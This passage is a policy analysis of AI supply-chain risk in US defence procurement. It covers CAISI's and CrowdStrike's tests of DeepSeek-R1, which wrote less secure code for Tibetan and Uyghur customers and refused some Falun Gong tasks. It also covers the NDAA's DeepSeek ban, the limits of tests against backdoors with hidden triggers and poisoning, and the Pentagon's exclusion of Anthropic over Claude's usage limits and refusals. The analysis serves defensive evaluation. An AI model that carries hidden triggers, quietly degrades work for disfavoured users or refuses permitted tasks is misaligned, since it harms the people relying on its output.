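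CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements are specific enough to take seriously, but most of the American models in the comparison are not available for download. A contractor with a closed network would therefore have to choose between DeepSeek and something like gpt-oss, and NIST's summary gives no separate hijacking figure for gpt-oss. The results also don't cover the many models Chinese developers have released since, each of which needs its own test.

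### Does a mention of Tibet make the code worse?

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes another test, which looked at whether politically sensitive words affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. The researchers ran the full model themselves instead of using DeepSeek's app, which may have its own filters, so whatever they found had to come from the weights.

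They wrote 50 coding tasks and told the model whom it was working for, for example a financial institution based in Tibet. They used 121 versions of this description, including a blank one, and sent each combination five times:

answers per model = 121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250

The customer was irrelevant to the task, so the description should have made no difference. A second AI model rated how secure each answer was. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, the model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

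Without any description, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, which is easy to misread as half of all code being unsafe:

absolute increase = 27.2 − 19 = 8.2 percentage points

relative increase = 8.2 ÷ 19 ≈ 43 per cent

If a contractor had R1 write 1,000 programs for this customer, about 272 would be vulnerable, but about 190 of those would have been vulnerable anyway. Reviewing all the code therefore matters more than avoiding particular words.

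The Tibet figure is also weak evidence on its own, because the researchers collected only 250 answers for each description. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance would produce a rise this large about once in 70 comparisons, and the researchers made about 120. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the descriptions that made the code significantly less secure included mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), all of which Beijing treats as sensitive.

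In a follow-up with similar results, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur group. The application had a sign-up form and an administrator's panel but no login check, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

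R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal.

### Sabotage, censorship or weakness

These results could have three causes, and each would leave different traces.

| Cause | What it would produce | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
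| Plain weakness | Flaws on every subject | Vulnerable code in 19% of ordinary cases, and poor resistance to hijacking |
| Censorship training | Refusals and worse answers on subjects the Chinese state restricts | Refusals for Falun Gong, and less secure code for Tibet and the Uyghurs |
| Sabotage | Well-hidden, exploitable flaws in work for valuable targets | No such pattern reported |

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek probably trained its models to avoid certain subjects. R1 may then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this may have made it worse at unrelated tasks such as coding. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. Nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm the explanation without its training records.

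The flawed code also looks more like an accident than sabotage. In one Tibetan example, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, handled users' data unsafely and produced code that was not valid PHP, the language requested. A saboteur would want the program to run, because nobody deploys one that fails immediately. The descriptions also included several American technology and security companies, such as CrowdStrike. These would be better targets for Chinese intelligence than a fictional Tibetan bank, yet the examples of significant effects all concern politically sensitive groups and places.

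The evidence supports ordinary weakness as the explanation for CAISI's results and a side effect of censorship as the explanation for much of CrowdStrike's. Neither test could rule out a backdoor with a secret trigger, since the testers would have had to guess the trigger. A flaw can also be dangerous even if nobody planted it, as with the test port in Actel's chip. For example, a foreign intelligence service that knows when a popular model writes weak code can look for systems that use that code.

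### What the DeepSeek ban covers

Congress restricted the use of DeepSeek's AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The act gave the Pentagon 30 days to order the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems, and gave contractors the same 30 days to stop using it in work on Pentagon contracts. The term means AI developed by DeepSeek, its Chinese parent High Flyer, or any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 per cent.

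The ban applies to work on a Pentagon contract. A company that makes both missiles and washing machines may use DeepSeek for its work on the washing machines. But if all its programmers share one coding assistant that runs on DeepSeek, the company will have to keep the two kinds of work apart or remove the model everywhere.

For other Chinese AI, the act only required the Pentagon to consider issuing guidance. If the Pentagon decides that such AI is a national security risk, the guidance could exclude AI from any company that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, is under their unmitigated control, or is on certain US government lists. Contractors would then also have to stop using it. Without such guidance, section 1532 does not prevent a contractor from using Alibaba's Qwen models on a Pentagon contract.

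Published summaries often make the ban sound wider than it is. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a guide from the law firm Freshfields, defines covered AI to include AI from every company based in China. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* likewise describes a prohibition on systems from China. Congress did not write this wider ban into the law, but a cautious contractor might follow it anyway, since guidance could arrive at any time.

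The Pentagon can waive the ban case by case for research, for testing and other analysis, for military and intelligence operations, or for "mission critical functions". These grounds are broad, and the conditions are lighter than those for Chinese magnets. The Pentagon must take the steps it thinks necessary to reduce the risk, but section 1532 does not require the contractor to produce a plan for replacing the model. A separate provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, bars DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

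Freshfields expects companies will have to certify their compliance before they win a contract. A false certification could make them liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from businesses that deceive it. To certify honestly, a contractor has to know which models are in the software it buys.

### An American product on Chinese weights

An American company could download a Chinese model, train it further on aircraft maintenance manuals and sell it under its own name. The American company Perplexity did something similar in February 2025, when it released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

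Section 1532 applies to "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It does not define "successor" or mention models that others derive from DeepSeek's, so it is unclear whether it covers a DeepSeek model that an American company has altered. The altered model could still count as DeepSeek's AI, since DeepSeek's training produced most of what it can do. The section could also be read to exclude it, on the grounds that the American company developed the new product and "successor" refers only to DeepSeek's own later models.

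| Product | Does the DeepSeek ban apply? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's weights, unchanged, under an American name | Yes |
| DeepSeek's weights, retrained by an American company | Probably, but open to dispute |
| An American model that an American company trained on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not |
| Alibaba's weights, retrained by an American company | No |

The nationality of a model's weights is not a complete guide to its flaws, because a model can pick up flaws through distillation, which means training on another model's answers. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama, from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. It had largely the same biases as R1, and they were often stronger. The ban applies to this model because DeepSeek made it. But if an American company repeated the process, its model could have much the same flaws even though the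 weights and the developer were both American.

The poisoning experiments showed that retraining does not reliably remove inherited behaviour either. The maker of a product like R1 1776 can check whether the model now answers questions about Tibet, but would have to run a test like CrowdStrike's to learn whether the code it writes for Tibetan customers has improved.

Section 1532 restricts AI models based only on who developed them, whereas the Pentagon's rules for magnets will soon extend back to the mine. A percentage rule like the one in the Buy American Act would not help, because retraining may change every weight slightly, and a rule that counted changed weights as American would then classify the whole model as American. A more workable rule would require the seller to name the base model and any model whose answers it used for training. Buyers could verify part of this disclosure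 if they had the weights of both models, because light retraining leaves the weights close enough to the original that a comparison usually shows the two are related. Buyers of a hosted product could not make this comparison because they do not receive its weights.

### The security framework for military AI

The fiscal 2026 act also requires security rules for all AI that the Pentagon uses, wherever it was developed. Under Section 1513, the Pentagon must work with industry and universities to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards. The framework must address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and the monitoring of systems in use. Freshfields notes that it must also build on existing schemes such as CMMC, the Pentagon's certification of its contractors' cybersecurity.

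The framework will affect contractors once the Pentagon puts it into its procurement rules or takes "other similar action". According to Lawfare, the standards are likely to become requirements in all relevant contracts. Under the act, the Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against the disadvantages of slowing AI down. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) doubt that security will get much weight, because the Pentagon declared that "speed wins" in a strategy memo of January 2026.

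The Pentagon owed Congress a progress report on the framework by 16 June 2026. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as something to watch and urged Congress to examine the report closely. Other parts of the act have much later deadlines under section 1533, which orders a standard method for assessing AI models:

- By 1 June 2026, the Pentagon had to set up a team to write the method.
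- By 1 June 2027, the team must finish it.
- By 1 January 2028, the Pentagon must have assessed its major AI systems.

The last date falls almost three years after the release of DeepSeek-R1. Developers release new models every few weeks, so many of the first models to be assessed may be obsolete by then. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its procurement so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That deadline passed in early October, eight months before the assessment method is due.

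The duty to assess also applies only to systems that have at least 500 users a year within the department and are no longer in research or testing. The user threshold would exclude a targeting aid for 60 analysts but include a program that summarises meetings for thousands of staff. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may have very few users. Possible harm would be a better measure than the number of users.

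The fiscal 2027 act was not yet law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for software that automatically checks how well an AI system's data is protected. The software could help prevent theft or poisoning of the Pentagon's own data, but it could not help find a backdoor in a model that someone else trained.

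Earlier drafts were more ambitious. A House Armed Services subcommittee text proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon and a framework for deploying models rapidly. A reporting programme would be valuable because a flaw that one unit discovers may exist in every copy of the same model. In October 2026 a bipartisan group of senators introduced a separate bill. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

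### Checking a downloaded model

A contractor can run checks on any open-weight model without waiting for the framework, and most of them are inexpensive. For example, it might check a model that it wants to use to help engineers search maintenance manuals on a closed network.

A review of an AI model begins with its provenance: who developed it, which version it is, where the file came from and what base model it started from. Model-sharing platforms host many altered copies of popular models, some under very similar names, so an engineer in a hurry can easily download the wrong one.

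The next check is the file's hash, a short code that a program calculates from the whole file. A common type of hash has only 64 characters, even when the file is a 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion parameters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. The contractor calculates the hash of its copy and compares it with the one the developer published. But an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the published hash.

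A digital signature solves that problem. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker would have to steal the secret key or trick the contractor into trusting the wrong public key. A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well, so a correctly signed copy of R1 would still write worse code for Tibetan customers.

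The contractor then adds the model to a bill of materials, along with its datasets, base models and software libraries. When Congress gave contractors 30 days to stop using DeepSeek, a contractor with a complete list could have checked it for the model in minutes. The US government recognised the importance of such lists for ordinary software in 2021, but RUSI warns that the method is harder to apply to AI, because buyers cannot see some dependencies and outside services change constantly. Developers of open-weight models also seldom publish all their training data, so that part of the list is often blank.

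Before loading the model, the contractor should check the file format, since some older formats can carry malicious code. Newer ones, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and labels, though no format can prevent a backdoor in the numbers. Some downloads also include separate program files, which need their own review.

The first run should be on an isolated computer, where the contractor can record any attempt by the model to open files or contact a server. The contractor can also plant false instructions in a test manual to see whether the model follows them. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting where it will be used instead of relying on general benchmarks. In section 1534 of the fiscal 2026 act, Congress set up a task force to promote isolated environments of this kind, mainly so that staff can experiment and train safely.

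The number of tests limits what the contractor can conclude. Suppose the model passes 1,000 of them without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

The contractor can then be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent on inputs like those it tested. With 100,000 uses a year, that could still mean up to 300 failures. Smaller differences take more work to detect. To have a four-in-five chance of noticing a rise like the one from 19 to 27.2 per cent, a tester needs about 400 answers with the suspect phrase and another 400 without it. None of these tests can detect a trigger that the tester never types.

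Once the model has passed, the contractor should keep the tested version and refuse automatic updates. According to RUSI, attackers in the 2025 Shai-Hulud attack altered a handful of widely used software packages, and routine updates spread the changes to as many as 25,000 projects. However, refusing automatic updates delays repairs to known flaws until the contractor has tested them.

Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use. The contractor records what the model does, blocks unnecessary connections and has a person approve risky commands. If the model writes software, a separate program can scan the code for common vulnerabilities, whether they came from sabotage, censorship or a simple mistake.

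| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Wrong versions and banned developers | False or incomplete statements by the seller |
| File hash | Damage or changes after the developer published the hash | A hash that the attacker has replaced too |
| Signature | Copies altered by someone without the developer's key | Bad behaviour in the genuine model, or a stolen key |
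| Bill of materials | Products that contain a component later found to be unsafe | Undeclared components and unpublished training data |
| Code-free file format | Malicious code in the weights file | Backdoors in the weights, and code in other files |
| Isolated test | Attempts to connect out, frequent failures, easy hijacking | Rare failures and unknown triggers |
| Fixed version | Unexpected changes through updates | Flaws in the version that the contractor kept |
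| Monitoring | Unusual activity after deployment | Harm that looks like normal work |

The checks complement one another, but a model could pass every check before the last row, monitoring, if its developer had put a backdoor with a rare trigger in the original weights. Monitoring might catch the backdoor only after the damage had begun.

### Bans by country or checks on every model?

The best argument for a ban is that a contractor cannot prove that a model has no backdoor, so it makes sense to ask who had the opportunity and the motive to plant one. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Beijing could also secretly pressure a developer, and a foreign customer would have no court to turn to. A ban is also quick to apply, while CAISI needs time to evaluate each new model.

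But a ban by nationality excludes models for their origin, which is a poor guide to how they behave. Strangers can poison the public web pages that American developers train on, and a thief with access to an American company's weights could alter them. Models from any country may also carry the preferences of the people who made them. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek with Grok, an American chatbot, on this point. A contractor that treats an American label as proof of safety could therefore be less secure than one that tests every model.

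A ban also means some loss of performance, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. For searching manuals, an American model some months behind is usually good enough. The loss is greater for work such as finding software flaws, where a stronger model may catch some that a weaker one misses. Even for this work, an armed force may be able to run an American company's closed model on a secure network, if the two can agree on terms.

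RUSI suggests matching the requirements to the stakes. In Section 6603 of the fiscal 2026 act, Congress calls for testing standards for publicly available models in classified environments, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Excluding Chinese models from weapons, classified networks and code that will run on either is reasonable, because substitutes exist and a hidden trigger could cost lives. A Chinese model used to translate public documents on an isolated computer should need only the checks that apply to any other model.

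The present law instead bans DeepSeek for both kinds of work and leaves Alibaba's models open to both until the Pentagon issues guidance. It also lets a seller retrain the weights to avoid the question of whether the ban applies. Requiring every AI supplier to disclose its base model would add little work, since the supplier nearly always knows it. The Pentagon could then apply a ban to the models it is meant to exclude, and contractors would know which findings from CAISI or CrowdStrike concern the products they already use.

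## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the Claude family of AI models because their American maker, Anthropic, would not let the armed forces use them for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon objected to the company's terms of sale, whereas Congress banned DeepSeek's models because of who made them. To exclude Claude, the Pentagon used two laws that protect government computer systems against sabotage and similar risks. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether it acted lawfully.

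### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts, which neither side disputed.

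The terms of use already included the two limits. Pentagon users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and launches a strike without a person deciding to.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to include a similar clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. Hegseth answered that the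 Pentagon had other suppliers, none of which would hold "veto power" over it.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, refused publicly on 26 February.

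The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made formal determinations under both laws. But negotiations continued, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who led them for the Pentagon, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here".

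### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and applies only to the Pentagon. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too. Both let officials exclude a supplier without following the usual procedure for barring a government contractor, but their definitions and safeguards differ.

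| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology that agencies buy or use |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or otherwise manipulating a product |
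| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Main safeguard | Congress receives an explanation of the alternatives considered | The supplier receives notice and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay in an emergency |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

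Because of the last difference, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington. The courts had few precedents. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either power, in September 2025. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials more often give such a label to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments.

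### Could Anthropic disable a model already in use?

The Pentagon based its reasoning under the older law on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation if it believed the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He also feared that the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

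Two Anthropic executives answered in sworn statements. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business, said that once Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it has no access to it and cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users type. He said the model does not change by itself, and that improving it means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it.

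These witnesses work for Anthropic, but the Pentagon offered no evidence against their testimony and eventually dropped the point. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from new versions. In May Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had "abandoned" part of its case, according to MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says*.

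A vendor's power over a model depends on where the model runs:

| Arrangement | What the vendor can do | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor hosts the model | Block requests, change the model or close the account | Keep a second supplier ready |
| The buyer runs a copy that the vendor cannot reach | Nothing further, though refusals from training remain | Test the copy and keep it |
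| The vendor trains the next version | Add refusals or hidden behaviour, or withhold the version | Test it first, or stay with the old one |

Buyers of a hosted model can use it only as long as the vendor consents. This dependence also worries European governments that rely on American suppliers. Claude Gov (second row of the table) is the version for national security users. Its only monitoring tool cannot interrupt the model, and it records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see.

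A fixed copy may still refuse some of its user's requests. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles and has blocked certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes. Refusals learned in training stay in the weights, even on an isolated network. But the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems and could not see whether users obeyed them.

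The Pentagon's remaining worry was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model on realistic tasks and had not shown that these tests would miss a planted flaw. Tests can miss a backdoor in any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

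The Pentagon could also refuse a new version and keep the old one. The old model would still work but would fall behind as other developers released better ones. Withholding the next model is therefore the vendor's most practical way to put pressure on a customer that already has its own copy.

### The California ruling

On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law. She called the idea that this law let the government brand an American company this way "Orwellian", as SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reported. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

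Her central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's own memo was strong evidence, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Officials' actions also fitted poorly with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, Michael still wanted a contract the day after the determination, and in April White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence.

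Judge Lin also found that the designation did not fit section 3252, which she read as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and the letters to Congress did not discuss any. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating the contract. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the decision only after it had sued, and Judge Lin held that this violated its right to due process.

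However, she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also confirmed that the Pentagon is free to choose another AI supplier.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the judge had given too little weight to operational uncertainty. Thayer argued that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over its lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the Washington case.

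### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit considered only the 2018 act. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad. The Pentagon could not be certain that Claude would perform as needed. Katsas wrote that it reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

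The California record makes the incidents look less serious. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, met refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic solved the problem with its partners. In the dispute over the operation, an Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software supplier, but the Pentagon identified no attempt to stop the use. Amodei also told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection. But the majority had to decide whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, which did not require proof that Anthropic had already interfered.

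On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. On due process, the majority found it sufficient that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision.

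Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. At the hearing in May, she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision, and Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

### Why the courts disagreed, and what comes next

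The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. One refers to an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, and the other to "any person" who might "manipulate" one. An American supplier fits the second description more easily. But "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests something more hostile than an unwelcome contract term. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's records describe a different kind of threat.

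The judges drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and raised a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout those two years and that the Pentagon acted only after negotiations failed. Timing alone cannot show which conclusion is right, because Anthropic's final refusal was itself a public statement.

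Other evidence supports each side. Michael's complaints about the press support Judge Lin's view. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's, because it demanded a contract term and did not ask Anthropic to keep quiet. But the government's lawyers weakened that argument in California when they said that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk.

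On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former national security officials supported the request.

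The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court changes the outcome, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act, even though Anthropic won its California case over the older law.

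### Does an open refusal belong with sabotage?

The Pentagon's case is strongest from the user's point of view. If a model refuses a lawful order during an operation, the mission may fail whether a spy planted the refusal or the developer trained it in for ethical reasons. A contract limit can also make officers hesitate, because they may not know whether a particular use is allowed. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions in real time, by telephone. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable.

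The Pentagon also argued that ending its own contract would not solve the problem, because other contractors might still build Claude into their products. Judge Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, so they might not cover every product that contains Claude.

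A buyer can plan for a limit it knows about by reading the terms and, if it rejects them, choosing another supplier before any operation depends on the product. It cannot do this with hidden sabotage, which is why Congress allowed drastic measures against it. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that a government that distrusted Claude could simply stop doing business with the company. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, answered that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

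The Pentagon's timetable only partly supports that answer. The department barred Anthropic from new work immediately but allowed up to six months to remove Claude from existing systems. That is a long time to keep using software from a supplier suspected of sabotage. The delay makes more sense as a way to change suppliers without disrupting military operations while the United States was at war.

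Treating the two alike could also make suppliers less open. An AI company that discloses where its model is unreliable could now lose business, like a contractor that reports a Chinese part, while a competitor that signs first and doesn't mention its doubts would not. The Pentagon would then learn about a model's weaknesses later, perhaps during an operation.

The Pentagon had good reason to look for another supplier, since it should not depend on a critical tool whose terms it rejects. But that is a problem of the supplier's control over the tool, and there is little evidence that Anthropic would tamper with its models. Clear contract terms, a tested copy that the vendor cannot change and a second supplier would all reduce that problem without the Pentagon having to call the company a potential saboteur.

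### Removing Claude from defence work

Contractors first had to work out which order applied to them. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February banned "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. The government later conceded in court that no law allowed this ban. The formal exclusion was narrower and stopped contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained. Amodei told customers that their other work was unaffected, according to a summary on daily.dev.

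| A contractor's use of Claude | Announcement of 27 February | Formal exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a product for the Pentagon | Banned | Banned |
| As a tool for work on a Pentagon contract | Banned | Banned |
| For payroll or civilian customers | Banned | Allowed |
| Keeping software that Claude helped to write | Unclear | Unclear |

The case in the last row caused particular trouble. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" over products that already contained work done with Claude's help. A company can switch off a coding assistant quickly, but it may have no record of which lines the assistant wrote. Finished code no longer depends on the model, so rewriting those lines would do little to address a fear that Claude might refuse a task in future. Rewriting would make more sense if the fear is that Claude inserted hidden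 flaws, though a review of the code would address that more directly.

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days and told officials to write the ban into all current and future contracts. Judge Lin dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September. Contractors had had only 30 days to drop DeepSeek, but far more defence software probably depended on Claude. Suppose a contractor needed 240 days to choose another model, adapt its product and get the new version approved:

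time without a working product = 240 − 180 = 60 days

A contractor that had already tested a second model might need only 90 days and would lose no time at all.

Many customers reacted before they knew what the law required. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, even though the agency is not part of the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue was still growing in the spring. Judge Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April and saw only a "relatively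 contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

The September ruling also leaves contractors less certain about their other AI suppliers. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now count as a supply chain risk. Most AI companies restrict how customers may use their models, so a contractor cannot assume that an American supplier will remain acceptable. Contractors can prepare by recording where they use each model and designing their products so that the model can be replaced.

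## European limits on foreign parts and foreign control of weapons

In March 2025, news outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it sells to allies. It had just cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and Europeans wondered what it might one day withhold from them. As in the Anthropic dispute, they feared that a supplier could interfere with a product it had already delivered, although with the F-35 the supplier would only have to withdraw its support.

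### No switch, but little independence

Swiss and American officials have denied that the F-35 has a "kill switch", and nobody has produced evidence of one. *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, a statement from the Swiss defence ministry (DDPS), ruled out remote control or blocking of the aircraft and said that Switzerland needs nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. According to *There Is No Kill Switch*, the American office that runs the F-35 programme promised all users full support.

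These denials leave the more practical dependence untouched. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* describes three things that foreign users get from the United States:

- **Software.** A network called ALIS, which a successor called ODIN is gradually replacing, manages maintenance, orders parts and loads data onto the aircraft.
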